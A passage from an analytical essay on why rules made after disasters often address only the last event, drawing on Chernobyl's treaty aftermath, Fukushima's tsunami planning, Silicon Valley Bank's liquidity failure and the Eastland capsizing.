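The governments at the special session knew this. IAEA's *Provisional Record of the Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1987) records Denmark's delegate saying that agreeing on how to notify and help each other after an accident was not enough. Norway's delegate hoped that nobody would need to use the conventions, and called for strict international requirements for existing plants as well as new ones. Finland's delegate thought it much more important to prevent accidents than to limit their effects.

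The IAEA already had a large body of safety standards, but they were voluntary. In a 1983 survey, only nine countries said they had officially endorsed the standards or used them as a regulatory requirement, and three of those had no operating nuclear plants. The dispute was over whether to make some of the standards compulsory and let outsiders check compliance. The table shows some of the positions governments took, with the number of power reactors each country was operating in mid-1991, as listed in GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991).

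| Country | Position in September 1986 | Reactors in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Binding standards, with IAEA specialists checking compliance | 0 |
| Ireland | An international safety inspectorate | 0 |
| Netherlands | IAEA standards should become more binding | 2 |
| West Germany | Mandatory standards and regular international reviews | 21 (united Germany) |
| Canada | States alone can and should ensure that their plants comply | 19 |
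| United Kingdom | An international inspectorate is not possible | 37 |
| France | A state cannot delegate its responsibility for safety | 55 |
| United States | Each country is responsible for its own programme | 111 |

The countries that objected were mostly those with the most reactors, as one might expect, since they would have borne most of the cost and the inspections. The clear exception was West Germany, whose environment minister asked for mandatory standards and offered German plants for regular review, according to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987). Iraq insisted on full respect for sovereignty even though it had no power reactor, so the split was not simply between users and non-users of nuclear power.

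Some of the objections had merit. Britain pointed out that reactors differed, that inspectors would face language problems, and that they needed to be based permanently near the plants they inspected. France feared that national authorities would feel less responsible if an international body shared their job. The United States, as quoted by GAO, worried about a "tendency towards settling upon the lowest common denominator". The American argument is the weakest, because a minimum standard doesn't stop any country from doing better.

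Blix explained to the session why nuclear power had fewer binding international rules than aviation or shipping. Aircraft share the air and ships share sea lanes, so they obviously need common rules, whereas a reactor stays on one country's territory. Chernobyl had weakened that reasoning, and he asked governments to consider whether they could agree on some basic mandatory rules. The Soviet Union proposed a broader "international regime" for nuclear safety, including an agreement to follow the IAEA's technical recommendations. But the IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986) for the session reaffirmed that each country "is itself responsible" for the safety of its nuclear facilities, and the session produced no treaties other than the two conventions.

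### From operators' errors to design

The explanation of the accident available in September 1986 would have been a poor guide for anyone writing a prevention treaty. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of 13 experts advising the IAEA, based its first report, INSAG-1, on what the Soviet delegation told the August meeting. INSAG-1 attributed the accident to an extraordinary series of human errors and broken rules, which the reactor's particular features made worse.

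Many speakers at the special session took the same view. Blix said that operators' errors had caused the accident "to a large extent", and India's delegate described a chain of human mistakes. The delegate from Soviet Byelorussia went further, saying that safety now depended first on the people who ran a plant and how they worked with its machinery, rather than on the reactor's structure. But Britain's delegate observed that the Soviet Union had admitted mistakes in design as well as in operation and management, and France's said that when a machine lets a person make an error, the person is not the only cause.

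In 1992 the group published a revision, INSAG-7, which drew on newer Soviet investigations. It gave much more weight to the void coefficient, the control rods and the staff's lack of proper safety information. It also withdrew some of the charges against the operators. INSAG-1 had said, for example, that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such rule existed. A Soviet commission's report, printed with INSAG-7, found that nothing in the readings had required emergency action in the 36 seconds before the operator pressed the shutdown button. The group still thought that the operators had shown very poor judgment, above all in letting so few rods remain in the core. But the operators hadn't known that pressing the button with the reactor in that condition could blow it up.

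Some Soviet engineers had known that the rods could add power. Staff noticed the effect in 1983 while starting up an RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. The designers told other plants about it and planned to restrict how far operators could raise the rods, but the restrictions never came into force.

A prevention treaty that relied on INSAG-1 would probably have concentrated on training and discipline in the control room. Both are worth having in any plant, but they would have done little about a shutdown system that could make an accident worse.

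### How the Soviet Union changed the reactors

The Soviet Union's 14 other plants like the one at Chernobyl supplied over 60% of its nuclear electricity, so closing them all would have been very costly. Soviet engineers instead began modifying them in 1986, though no treaty required it. The figures below for the main changes come from INSAG-7 and the World Nuclear Association, an industry body.

| Feature | Before | After |
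|---|---|---|
| Extra fixed absorbers in the core | None | About 80 |
| Control rods (or their equivalent) kept in the core in normal running | 26 to 30 | 43 to 48 |
| Share of fissile uranium in the fuel | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Time to insert the control rods fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown system | None | 24 rods in about 2.5 seconds |
| Void coefficient | +4.5β | +0.7β |

The first three changes work together. With more solid absorber in the core, the water absorbs a smaller share of the neutrons, so reactivity rises less when water turns to steam. Richer fuel makes up for the neutrons lost to the extra absorbers.

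The last row is the most important. Most neutrons leave a splitting atom at once, but roughly half a per cent emerge seconds later, and that delay makes a reactor controllable. This delayed share is written as β. If the chain reaction gains more than 1β, it can grow on the immediate neutrons alone, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. Turning all the water into steam would have added 4.5β on the old figure but adds less than 1β on the new one, so boiling by itself should no longer start such a surge. The engineers also redesigned the rods to remove the column of water below the graphite.

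Later closures also happened outside the safety treaties. Ukraine shut the last reactor at Chernobyl in 2000 after an agreement with the G7 countries and the European Commission. Lithuania closed its two RBMKs, in 2004 and 2009, as a condition of joining the European Union.

### How general is a duty to notify?

The 1986 conventions did not address the cause of the accident, but a treaty that did would have been narrow. It might have banned positive void coefficients, or control rods with graphite ends, and it would have applied to about fifteen reactors in a country that was already changing them. It would not have applied to reactors like those at Fukushima, in which boiling weakens the chain reaction. The notification duty avoided this problem because it defined an accident by its effects abroad.

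Brazil soon sought help under the Assistance Convention after an accident that did not involve a reactor. In September 1987, scavengers in Goiânia took a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic and broke open its caesium source. Four people died, and rules about reactor design would have made no difference.

The notification convention requires a government to notify other states and the IAEA, but not to warn its own people. Most of the radioactivity from Chernobyl stayed in the Soviet Union, where about 30 people died in the first months and the authorities evacuated more than 116,000. Prompt notice to the IAEA and Sweden would not have helped the residents of Pripyat, the town next to the plant, who waited about a day and a half for the order to leave.

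How much a warning helps people abroad depends on what their governments do with it. In 1986 governments disagreed widely about how much radioactive iodine made milk unfit to drink. Blix listed limits of 2,000 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) in Britain and Sweden, 1,000 in Poland, 500 in Hungary, 370 in Austria, and 20 in the West German state of Hesse. Earlier notice would have given them all more time, but they would still have given the public contradictory advice. According to GAO, Austria paid its farmers nearly $70 million for contaminated crops, and West Germany paid more than $100 million.

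The duty also begins too late to prevent an accident. The notice about the control rods at Ignalina in 1983, three years before the explosion, could have saved the Chernobyl reactor. But the event at Ignalina was a near miss at most, and it would not have triggered the convention because no radioactive material escaped. The IAEA had a separate system for sharing reports of incidents at nuclear plants, but in 1991 the country or the power company could still decide what to report, and the IAEA did not publish the reports. A duty to report near misses would have kept much of the notification duty's generality and might also have prevented accidents.

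The usual criticism is therefore right that there was a gap but wrong about how to fill it, because narrower rules about the RBMK would have added little once the Soviet Union had begun to modify its reactors. Other countries lacked a general obligation to find and correct dangerous designs of any kind, and in 1986 the states with the most reactors would not accept one.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

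In 1991, five years after the accident, GAO found that compliance with all international nuclear safety standards was still voluntary. The IAEA sent teams of experts to review plants, but only when a country invited them, and the host chose the reactor. The teams had visited about 15% of the world's power reactors, and seven countries with nuclear plants had received no visit. They reviewed how plants were operated rather than how they were designed, so a visit to Chernobyl before 1986 would not necessarily have exposed the fault in the control rods.

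As Eastern Europe opened up, Western governments learned more about old Soviet-designed reactors that lacked emergency cooling or a strong containment building. An IAEA conference in 1991 recommended preparing an outline for a safety convention, and GAO advised the US State Department to reconsider its opposition to mandatory standards.

States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land and sets general duties on their design and licensing. Article 6 requires a state to review the safety of its existing plants and urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If the state cannot bring a plant up to standard, it should plan to close the plant as soon as practically possible, although it may take account of its energy needs and the social and economic effects.

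The convention relies on peer pressure. About every three years, each state reports on how it is meeting its obligations, the other parties send written questions, and they all meet to discuss the answers. There are no international inspections and no penalties for a poor report. The duties are binding but general, a compromise between the two sides of 1986.

The convention covers accidents from any cause, so it is much less backward-looking than a ban on the RBMK's faults would have been. But a state can take part conscientiously and still miss a serious danger. Japan had gone through four rounds of peer review by March 2011, when a tsunami overwhelmed the defences of the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down.

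### The conventions during Fukushima

The system created in 1986 served its basic purpose. Japan contacted the IAEA on the day of the 2011 earthquake, and the IAEA's emergency centre began passing information to other governments, so there was nothing like the two-day silence after Chernobyl.

The quality of the information was a bigger problem. Within days Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, publicly asked Japan for faster and more detailed reports, and he flew to Tokyo to press the request. The plant had lost power, which left its operators without many readings, so no legal duty could have made them report fully. In April the plant's owner released about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no proper warning. Japan's government later acknowledged that it should have informed its neighbours better.

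Governments again gave conflicting advice. Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant, while the United States told its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away. The IAEA's role under the convention was mainly to relay what Japan reported, and it had no clear mandate to publish its own forecast of how the accident might develop. In an action plan that September, its member states asked it to take on that work. Much of the foreign help reached Japan through direct offers from other governments, and the Assistance Convention played a secondary role.

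### Why the 2015 amendment became a declaration

Fukushima also reopened the argument about binding rules on design. Switzerland proposed adding a sentence to Article 18 of the 1994 convention that would have required states to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the plant for years. The last and most contentious part of the proposal would have applied the same objectives to existing plants, to guide improvements.

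The proposal set a result that a plant should achieve whatever went wrong, not only in a tsunami. But a country with dozens of old reactors might have to fit filters, stronger containment or extra cooling systems at great expense, and operators might face lawsuits over plants that fell short.

The United States led the opposition. American officials argued, with some reason, that an amendment would take many years to enter into force. Three-quarters of the parties would have had to ratify it, and it would then have bound only those that did, leaving two sets of obligations under one convention. Supporters could in principle have forced a vote at the diplomatic conference in Vienna in February 2015, where a two-thirds majority of all the parties could have adopted the amendment. But winning without the United States, which had the most reactors, would have achieved little, so they settled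 for a text that everyone could accept.

The Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety keeps much of the Swiss wording for new plants. It asks for regular safety assessments of existing plants, and for timely improvements where these are "reasonably practicable". The declaration is not legally binding, although the parties agreed to cover its principles in their reports for the peer reviews. The European Union had already adopted a legally binding directive in July 2014. The directive sets a similar objective for new reactors and requires member states to use that objective as a reference for improving old ones.

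## Why rule-makers settle on one part of a disaster

Officials knew about the parts of the problem that the 1975 and 1986 rules left out, so ignorance can't be the main explanation. Between a disaster and a rule, people decide what to worry about, what caused the accident, which remedies to consider, what text they can defend and what other parties will accept. Each of these decisions can drop part of the problem from consideration.

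### Vivid events and short memories

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named this habit the availability heuristic and tested it in ten studies. In one, people heard a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and the others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, who tried to write the names down, remembered nearly two-thirds of the famous names on average (12.3 out of 19) but fewer than half of the others (8.4 out of 20).

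A second study asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because words are easier to recall by their first letter. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, reports that a replication with about 2,900 people found the same bias.

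After a disaster, this habit would make a repeat seem more likely than it is. It may also make other accidents harder to imagine, since a compelling scenario tends to keep people from thinking of others. Tversky and Kahneman quote Robert Kates's 1962 research, which described people who managed land on flood plains as "very much prisoners of their experience". These people seemed to assume that they didn't need to worry about floods worse than the recent ones.

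Flood insurance purchases give some idea of how long worry lasts after a flood. American homeowners decide every year whether to buy insurance, and the price does not rise because their town has flooded. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, followed communities across the United States over 18 years and 643 flood disasters. In flooded communities, the share of homeowners with insurance rose by as much as 9%, then fell steadily until the effect was no longer detectable after nine years. Most of these places had decades of flood records, so residents could learn little about their risk from one more flood. Insurance also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had stayed dry but received the same local television as the flooded ones. That rise was no larger when the two communities had similar flood histories.

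Forgetting is only one possible reason for the decline. Insurance take-up fell back to its old level faster in growing communities, which suggests that part of the decline came from newcomers who had never seen the flood. Turnover also leaves ministries and parliaments with fewer people who remember a disaster.

People do sometimes learn something lasting from a disaster. In *Learning from experience*, Petkov and Ortega (2025) found that the rise in insurance after one large flood vanished within three years inside the official flood zone but persisted just outside it. Residents outside the zone may have learned of a danger that the official map had not shown them, while those inside already knew of it.

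News coverage may explain less of this than it seems to. Textbooks often say that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as murder and tornadoes, because the media report them so heavily. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 American study behind this claim and later studies from Germany and Switzerland. Coverage strongly favoured dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates were reliably biased only in the original data. People seemed to rely more on cases among those they knew. Estimating yearly deaths from familiar causes is a different task from judging a rare catastrophe, so the flood results can still hold. But widespread questions about Chernobyl may be enough to focus ministers on it, even if neither they nor voters believe that another such disaster is imminent.

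### What investigators know in the first months

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the best-known experiments. Students read a short passage about an obscure event, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some received no ending, while others read a final sentence stating one of four possible outcomes, three of which were false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

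English-speaking students who were not told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Hearing an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. In one group, students who believed that Britain had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7 on average, against 4.1 from those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Students in a further experiment were asked to answer as if they had not been told the outcome, but they largely failed to do so. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful attempt to repeat the work, with 890 participants and a fairly large effect, and two failures.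 Other researchers have found hindsight bias in many settings, though, so the doubt is more about the size of the effect in these experiments than about whether hindsight bias exists.

Accident investigators know the outcome, so its most visible cause stands out to them and less visible contributing causes look like background. Early investigators also have few facts, and some of the people who could supply more have reasons to keep quiet. Both problems affected the first expert report on Chernobyl, which put too much of the blame on the operators. Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock (2017), in *Regulatory Crisis*, warn that people can accept official explanations of disasters too readily.

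Hindsight can distort judgments about numbers as well as causes. *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (Bennear, 2017) describes how people ask after a crisis why nobody did more to prevent it. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, a congressional inquiry found that engineers had designed the levees for "standard" hurricanes rather than the most severe ones. Engineers have to choose some storm to plan for, and a larger one is nearly always possible, but in hindsight their choice looks like an obvious mistake. An inquiry that asks only whether the levees were high enough for Katrina may never consider how the city should cope when water comes over the top.

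### Acting and learning

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn about at nearly the same time. Such an event can put a neglected problem at the top of the agenda within hours. It also helps anyone who already has a policy to promote, because they can propose it before the investigation is finished.

In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, Birkland distinguishes between learning from a disaster and merely acting after it, and describes five common patterns.

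| Investigation | Policy change | Birkland's example |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Abrupt | The USA PATRIOT Act, passed soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| Plainly incomplete | None that shows serious learning | The White House report on the lessons of Katrina |
| Carried out | Has little to do with the findings | The Department of Homeland Security, launched two days before the creation of the 9/11 commission |
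| Thorough | None, because of delay, cost or opposition | Some aviation safety investigations |
| Thorough | Follows from the findings | The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 |

Only the Columbia inquiry is an example of learning that led to change. Birkland calls reports written mainly for show "fantasy learning documents" and notes that their lessons often match what the writers already wanted. Engineers, for example, tend to recommend spending on infrastructure.

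Learning from a disaster can still produce a narrow rule. After the Columbia inquiry, NASA had to inspect heat shields much more closely and stop falling foam from damaging the wings. Those requirements were sensible, but they addressed only one type of failure. The shuttle Challenger had broken up in 1986 because of a faulty seal in a booster rocket, which no inspection of the heat shield would have found. The PATRIOT Act, by contrast, involved little learning but covered a very wide range of subjects, from surveillance to money laundering. Better investigations should make rules more accurate, but not necessarily broader.

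Rule-makers are also more likely to address the parts of a problem that already have a finished proposal. Romano, in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law*, argues that lawmakers responding to a financial crisis adopt "off-the-rack solutions" that often fit the problem badly. A milder version of this happened after Chernobyl, when the drafters turned the IAEA's existing guidelines on notification and assistance into treaties. Those guidelines were useful, and no comparable text on reactor design was as close to agreement.

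### Drafting against a repeat

Anyone who sponsors a bill after a disaster can expect to be asked, above all, whether it would have prevented that disaster. A sponsor whose bill targets the same kind of accident has a clear answer. A bill against another kind of accident might save more lives, but its sponsor has no recent victims to point to and has to explain why this disaster is a reason to pass it.

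Coglianese and Carrigan (2012) argue in *Oversight in Hindsight* that lawmakers writing under this pressure often misread the cause of a disaster. According to The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*, a summary of their chapter, critics and lawmakers usually blame regulation first, and politicians feel that they must make large changes quickly. Because the facts are still incomplete, politicians fill the gaps with what they already believe, whether they blame too little regulation or too much government interference. Some revive favourite projects that had lacked support. The resulting law may leave the real cause in place and can contribute to a later disaster.

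In The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Blame Game*, Coglianese gives the example of the 2010 explosion on Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling the Macondo well. Critics blamed the government's structure, which put drilling inspectors in the same agency as the people who collected revenue from oil companies. Governments can change that kind of structure, and after a disaster they often have the political will to do it. But reorganisation helps only when the structure caused the problem. The cause may instead be poor leadership, or the accident may have come from a risk that society has accepted. For example, countries that depend on cars accept road deaths rather than adopt a speed limit of five miles an hour, which would nearly eliminate them.

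*Has the U.S. Regulatory System Broken Down?* (Coglianese 2012) compares the regulatory system to a stalled car. The passengers can argue about what broke, but somebody has to look under the bonnet. This is good advice, although it is harder to follow when people are demanding an immediate fix. A disaster doesn't prove that regulation failed, but the outdated drilling rules that Black describes were a real gap at Macondo. Reorganising the regulator could not fill that gap, even if its old structure had also been a problem.

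Governments can also refuse to sign international rules, so negotiators tend to keep the provisions that least limit governments' control over their own banks or reactors, as they did in 1975 and 1986. Cost probably matters too. A duty to report accidents costs a government very little until it has one, while a design rule may require expensive work on every plant, including the many that will never have an accident.

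### Which crises brought broad reform

If these pressures were decisive, most crises would produce narrow rules. *Policy Shock*, a book comparing responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan, offers a partial test. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), also lists some disasters that may have led to no significant change. The table includes crises of both kinds and classifies each response by how much of the problem it addressed.

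| Crisis | Main response | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Great Depression, in the United States | Deposit insurance, securities regulation, and separation of commercial from investment banking | Broad |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | Double hulls for tankers, greater liability, and plans for cleaning up spills | Broad within oil pollution |
| Financial crisis of 2007–09 | The Dodd–Frank Act in the United States and the Basel III bank standards | Broad but slow |
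| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | A reorganised regulator and some new drilling rules | Fairly narrow |
| Fukushima, in Germany, 2011 | A decision to close all nuclear power plants | Removed the hazard |
| Hurricanes Katrina (2005) and Sandy (2012) | Possibly no significant regulatory change | Little or none |

Balleisen and colleagues also count American mass shootings among the disasters that may have changed little, although Congress passed a modest gun law in 2022 after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas.

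Narrow rules are therefore common but not inevitable. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists conditions that favor significant over cosmetic reform. It helps if the government had already worked hard on reforms that opponents blocked, if the harm was severe and had clear villains and victims, and if people felt the same thing could happen to them. A persuasive account of the crisis and a series of similar crises also help.

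The blocked reforms seem especially important. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, so it had proposals ready. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had postponed the closures only months before Fukushima. France kept its reactors after Fukushima and added emergency equipment. The two neighbours' earlier politics can explain why they responded so differently to the same accident. The pressures described above seem to favour whatever proposal is ready, whether it is broad or narrow.

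This is still weak evidence, because with so many conditions to choose from, someone who already knows the result can explain almost any outcome. Fischhoff's students made the same mistake. Balleisen and colleagues also deliberately chose cases in which some regulatory change usually followed, so their book cannot show how often crises lead to broad reform.

Early verdicts can also be wrong, because the whole process often takes a decade or more. Just four years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Balleisen tentatively listed it as a case of limited or cosmetic change. Someone judging the response to Chernobyl after four years would have seen the two conventions of 1986 but not the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came later.

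### A narrow rule or none

Defenders of hasty laws make the serious point that a crisis may be the only time a rule can pass. Public attention fades, as the flood insurance figures suggest, while the companies a rule would restrict remain interested. Wilmarth (2013), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, reports that as the Dodd–Frank Act approached its third anniversary, American regulators had missed the deadlines for more than 60% of the rules it required. Financial firms had lobbied to delay or weaken the rules and had challenged them in court. If Congress had waited several years for a full diagnosis of the crisis, the same firms might have stopped the Act itself.

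So the fair comparison is often between a narrow rule and no rule. Suppose a narrow rule is certain to pass now and would prevent 20 of the next 100 deaths. A broad rule would prevent 60, but it has to wait for a full inquiry and then has a one-in-four chance of passing. Waiting would prevent 15 deaths on average, so the narrow rule is better. Waiting would be better only if the broad rule had more than a one-in-three chance of passing.

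That calculation assumes that lawmakers must choose one rule or the other. If they can pass the narrow rule now and keep the one-in-four chance of replacing it with the broad one later, they would prevent 30 deaths on average. That average would be lower if the first rule made a second one harder to pass, for example by persuading people that the problem is solved.

Rules sometimes pass without a crisis. Romano (2024) classed as non-crisis laws 15 of the 25 banking laws that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an American bank regulator, considers the most important. The other ten were responses to the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s or the crisis of 2007–10. Romano's earlier work had described the enactment of major American financial regulation as "invariably crisis driven". Balleisen and colleagues give an example from environmental law, the Acid Rain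 Program of 1990, which no crisis preceded.

However, a simple count gives every law the same weight, and laws passed in crises have tended to have a greater regulatory effect. Waiting for calmer times is therefore more reasonable for a modest technical rule than for a large reform with powerful opponents. It is also more reasonable when a hasty rule might itself do harm, because having no rule may then be better.

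## When limits and fixes fit only the last event

A rule can address the right part of a disaster and still fail. Its limits may be too low for anything larger than the last event, as with tsunami defences in Japan and cash requirements for banks. The remedy may also create a new danger, as lifeboats did on an unstable ship and locked cockpit doors did on an airliner.

### The waves at Fukushima

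Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owns the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, planned for tsunamis from the start. Engineers in the 1960s commonly estimated the largest likely wave from records of past ones. TEPCO used the 1960 tsunami from Chile, which had reached 3.122 metres at or near the site. The later estimates in the table come from the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), and the height for 2011 comes from Synolakis and Kânoğlu's *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (2015).

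| Year | Basis of the estimate | Wave height at the coast |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | The 1960 wave from Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | An engineering society's method, which models historical earthquakes | 5.7 m |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 to 5.0 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation: a great earthquake anywhere along the offshore fault | 8.4 to 10.2 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation: a repeat of the tsunami of the year 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 m |
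| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer tide and seabed data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 m |

Water can rise further once it comes ashore. In one of the trial calculations, the water reached up to 15.7 metres on the plant's grounds. In 2011 it reached 15.5 metres.

TEPCO raised the plant's seawater pumps in response to the estimates of 2002 and 2009. It did not act on the trial calculations, which assumed earthquakes in places with no record of them. Instead it asked for more research, which was still unfinished in March 2011. Its staff later told the National Research Council's committee that nobody had recorded an earthquake of about magnitude 8 off Fukushima.

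TEPCO's *Results of the investigation regarding tsunami arrived in Fukushima Daiichi* (2011) reports water four to five metres deep around most of the seaward side of the main buildings. The flood disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency generators, many of which were in basements.

Records of past waves are usually too short to include the worst ones. Research from 2001 suggested that very large tsunamis might strike this coast every 800 to 1,100 years. If one comes every 1,000 years on average, there is a 94% chance that 60 years of measurements include none. But the chance of one during a plant's 40-year life is about 4%, which is very high for an event that can melt three reactors.

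Another company, Tohoku Electric, made better use of much the same history at its Onagawa plant, further north. In 1968 its engineers estimated a likely maximum of about three metres from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933. They also considered those of 869 and 1611, and set the ground level at 14.8 metres even though they didn't know how high the water had reached locally. The 2011 tsunami reached 13 metres there. The earthquake had lowered the site by a metre, so the margin was only about 80 centimetres, but the reactors shut down safely. TEPCO had cut a bluff of about 30 metres down to 10, partly to make it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater.

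Learning how high a sea wall should be by rebuilding it after each flood is expensive. After a tsunami in 1983, towns on the Japanese island of Okushiri received a sea wall 4.5 metres high. In 1993 an 11-metre flood went over it in places. Japan then spent more than $600 million, or about $130,000 per resident, on an 11-metre wall and other rebuilding. The new wall is as high as the 1993 flood, so a slightly larger tsunami could overtop it too.

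Other protections depend less on predicting a tsunami's height correctly. The National Research Council suggests that TEPCO could have moved generators and electrical equipment higher, sealed the buildings' entrances or put backup equipment on higher ground. These steps could have given staff more time, though they might not have saved the plant.

Two measures prompted by an earlier earthquake did help at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, although the main threat was a flood. After an earthquake affected another of its plants in 2007, TEPCO gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire system that could also pump water into the reactors. Like the notification duty of 1986, these measures could help regardless of what caused the accident.

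### Cash for thirty days

The Basel Committee's Liquidity Coverage Ratio, the 30-day cash rule that followed the crisis of 2007–09, sets a different kind of limit. It counts assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash, such as government bonds:

Liquidity Coverage Ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress, which must be at least 100%

The rule assumes that depositors will withdraw a certain share of each kind of deposit. The bank in this example is invented, but the percentages are the ones the Basel standard sets for ordinary items of each kind.

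| Item | Amount | Share assumed to move in 30 days | Effect on cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured household deposits | $400 million | 5% | –$20 million |
| Uninsured company deposits | $500 million | 40% | –$200 million |
| Loan repayments due | $80 million | 50% | +$40 million |

The net outflow is $180 million, so the bank needs that much in liquid assets to reach 100%. That amount is a fifth of its deposits and would be ample if customers left slowly.

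Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, lost its deposits much faster. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure describes a bank whose deposits were mostly uninsured and largely invested in long-term bonds. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, when the state regulator closed the bank. The actual and expected withdrawals together came to about 85% of deposits. At the same rate, the invented bank's customers would have asked for $765 million in two days, more than four times its reserve.

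The bank runs of 2008 were much slower than the run on SVB. Washington Mutual lost about $19 billion over 16 days, and Wachovia about $10 billion over eight. SVB's customers belonged to a close network of investors and companies, and they could follow the panic on social media and move their money at once.

The full rule didn't apply to SVB because a 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's 2019 rules had relaxed the requirements for banks of its size. A version at 70% of full strength would have applied to it from late 2023. The Federal Reserve calculates that in February 2023 SVB would have met the weaker version, with a ratio of 102.5%, but would have fallen about $14 billion short of the full one, with a ratio of 82.6%.

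Those two figures imply that the full rule assumed a net outflow of about $80 billion in 30 days. A bank with exactly that much in liquid assets could have paid everyone on 9 March, but not the following day. So the full rule would not have been enough once the run had started.

It might have made a run less likely, since SVB would have had to publish its ratio every quarter and either raise more cash or change its business. But the bank already had a warning from its own liquidity stress tests, which it failed repeatedly from July 2022, and its managers switched to less conservative assumptions.

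In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Kupiec (2023) argued that SVB's weakness was obvious from ordinary regulatory reports and that the 2018 law "had nothing to do with the failure". The first point usefully corrects the idea that supervisors lacked only a better formula. The second goes too far, because a $14 billion shortfall under a binding rule would have been harder to ignore than a failed internal test.

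### The wrong interest-rate scenario

The Federal Reserve also tests whether large banks could survive a bad recession, but its severe scenario for 2022 would have missed SVB's main problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, a briefing for Congress, points out that the scenario assumed very low and falling rates on government bonds. That assumption was natural, because rates had also fallen in the 2008 recession.

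Existing bonds gain value when interest rates fall and lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 2% a year loses about 16% of its price if new bonds pay 4%. At the end of 2022, one group of SVB's bonds had a book cost of $28.6 billion and a market value of $26.1 billion. In the official scenario, bonds like these would have gained value.

SVB never took the official test. Its first was due in 2024, but under the older rules it would have taken one every year from 2020. The Federal Reserve's review notes that the older rules would also have made SVB run its own tests, with scenarios fitted to its particular risks. Those tests might have helped more than the official one, if SVB's managers had chosen the scenarios honestly. The review also warns against reforms that address only SVB's case, and says changes should reflect "a broader range of potential scenarios that may have not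 yet materialized".

In October 2023, the Basel Committee reported on that year's bank failures. It proposed no immediate change to the Liquidity Coverage Ratio, but called for stronger supervision and more analysis of whether its liquidity standards had worked. In July 2024, it revised the interest-rate shocks that banks use to measure their possible losses. The old shocks were based on interest rates between 2000 and 2015, and the new ones use data up to 2023. This is an improvement, but the Committee still bases the size of the shocks on past events, now including the latest one.

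### The Eastland's lifeboats

The passenger steamer *Eastland* rolled over at its dock in Chicago on 24 July 1915, killing 844 people. Earlier that month, its owners had added lifeboats and rafts in response to rules that followed the sinking of the *Titanic* in 1912. gCaptain's *Titanic Movie* concludes that the *Eastland* very likely would not have capsized if not for the *Titanic*. Hilton's *Eastland* (1995) also blames the added boats and other alterations.

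But the ship was dangerous long before 1912. Christensen (2015) writes in *Remembering The Eastland* that the builder apparently shortened the design by 60 feet and added a passenger deck without testing how this affected its stability. In July 1904 the *Eastland* leaned so far to both sides that it nearly capsized. After more such incidents, the owners advertised in newspapers, offering a reward to anyone who could show that the ship was unseaworthy.

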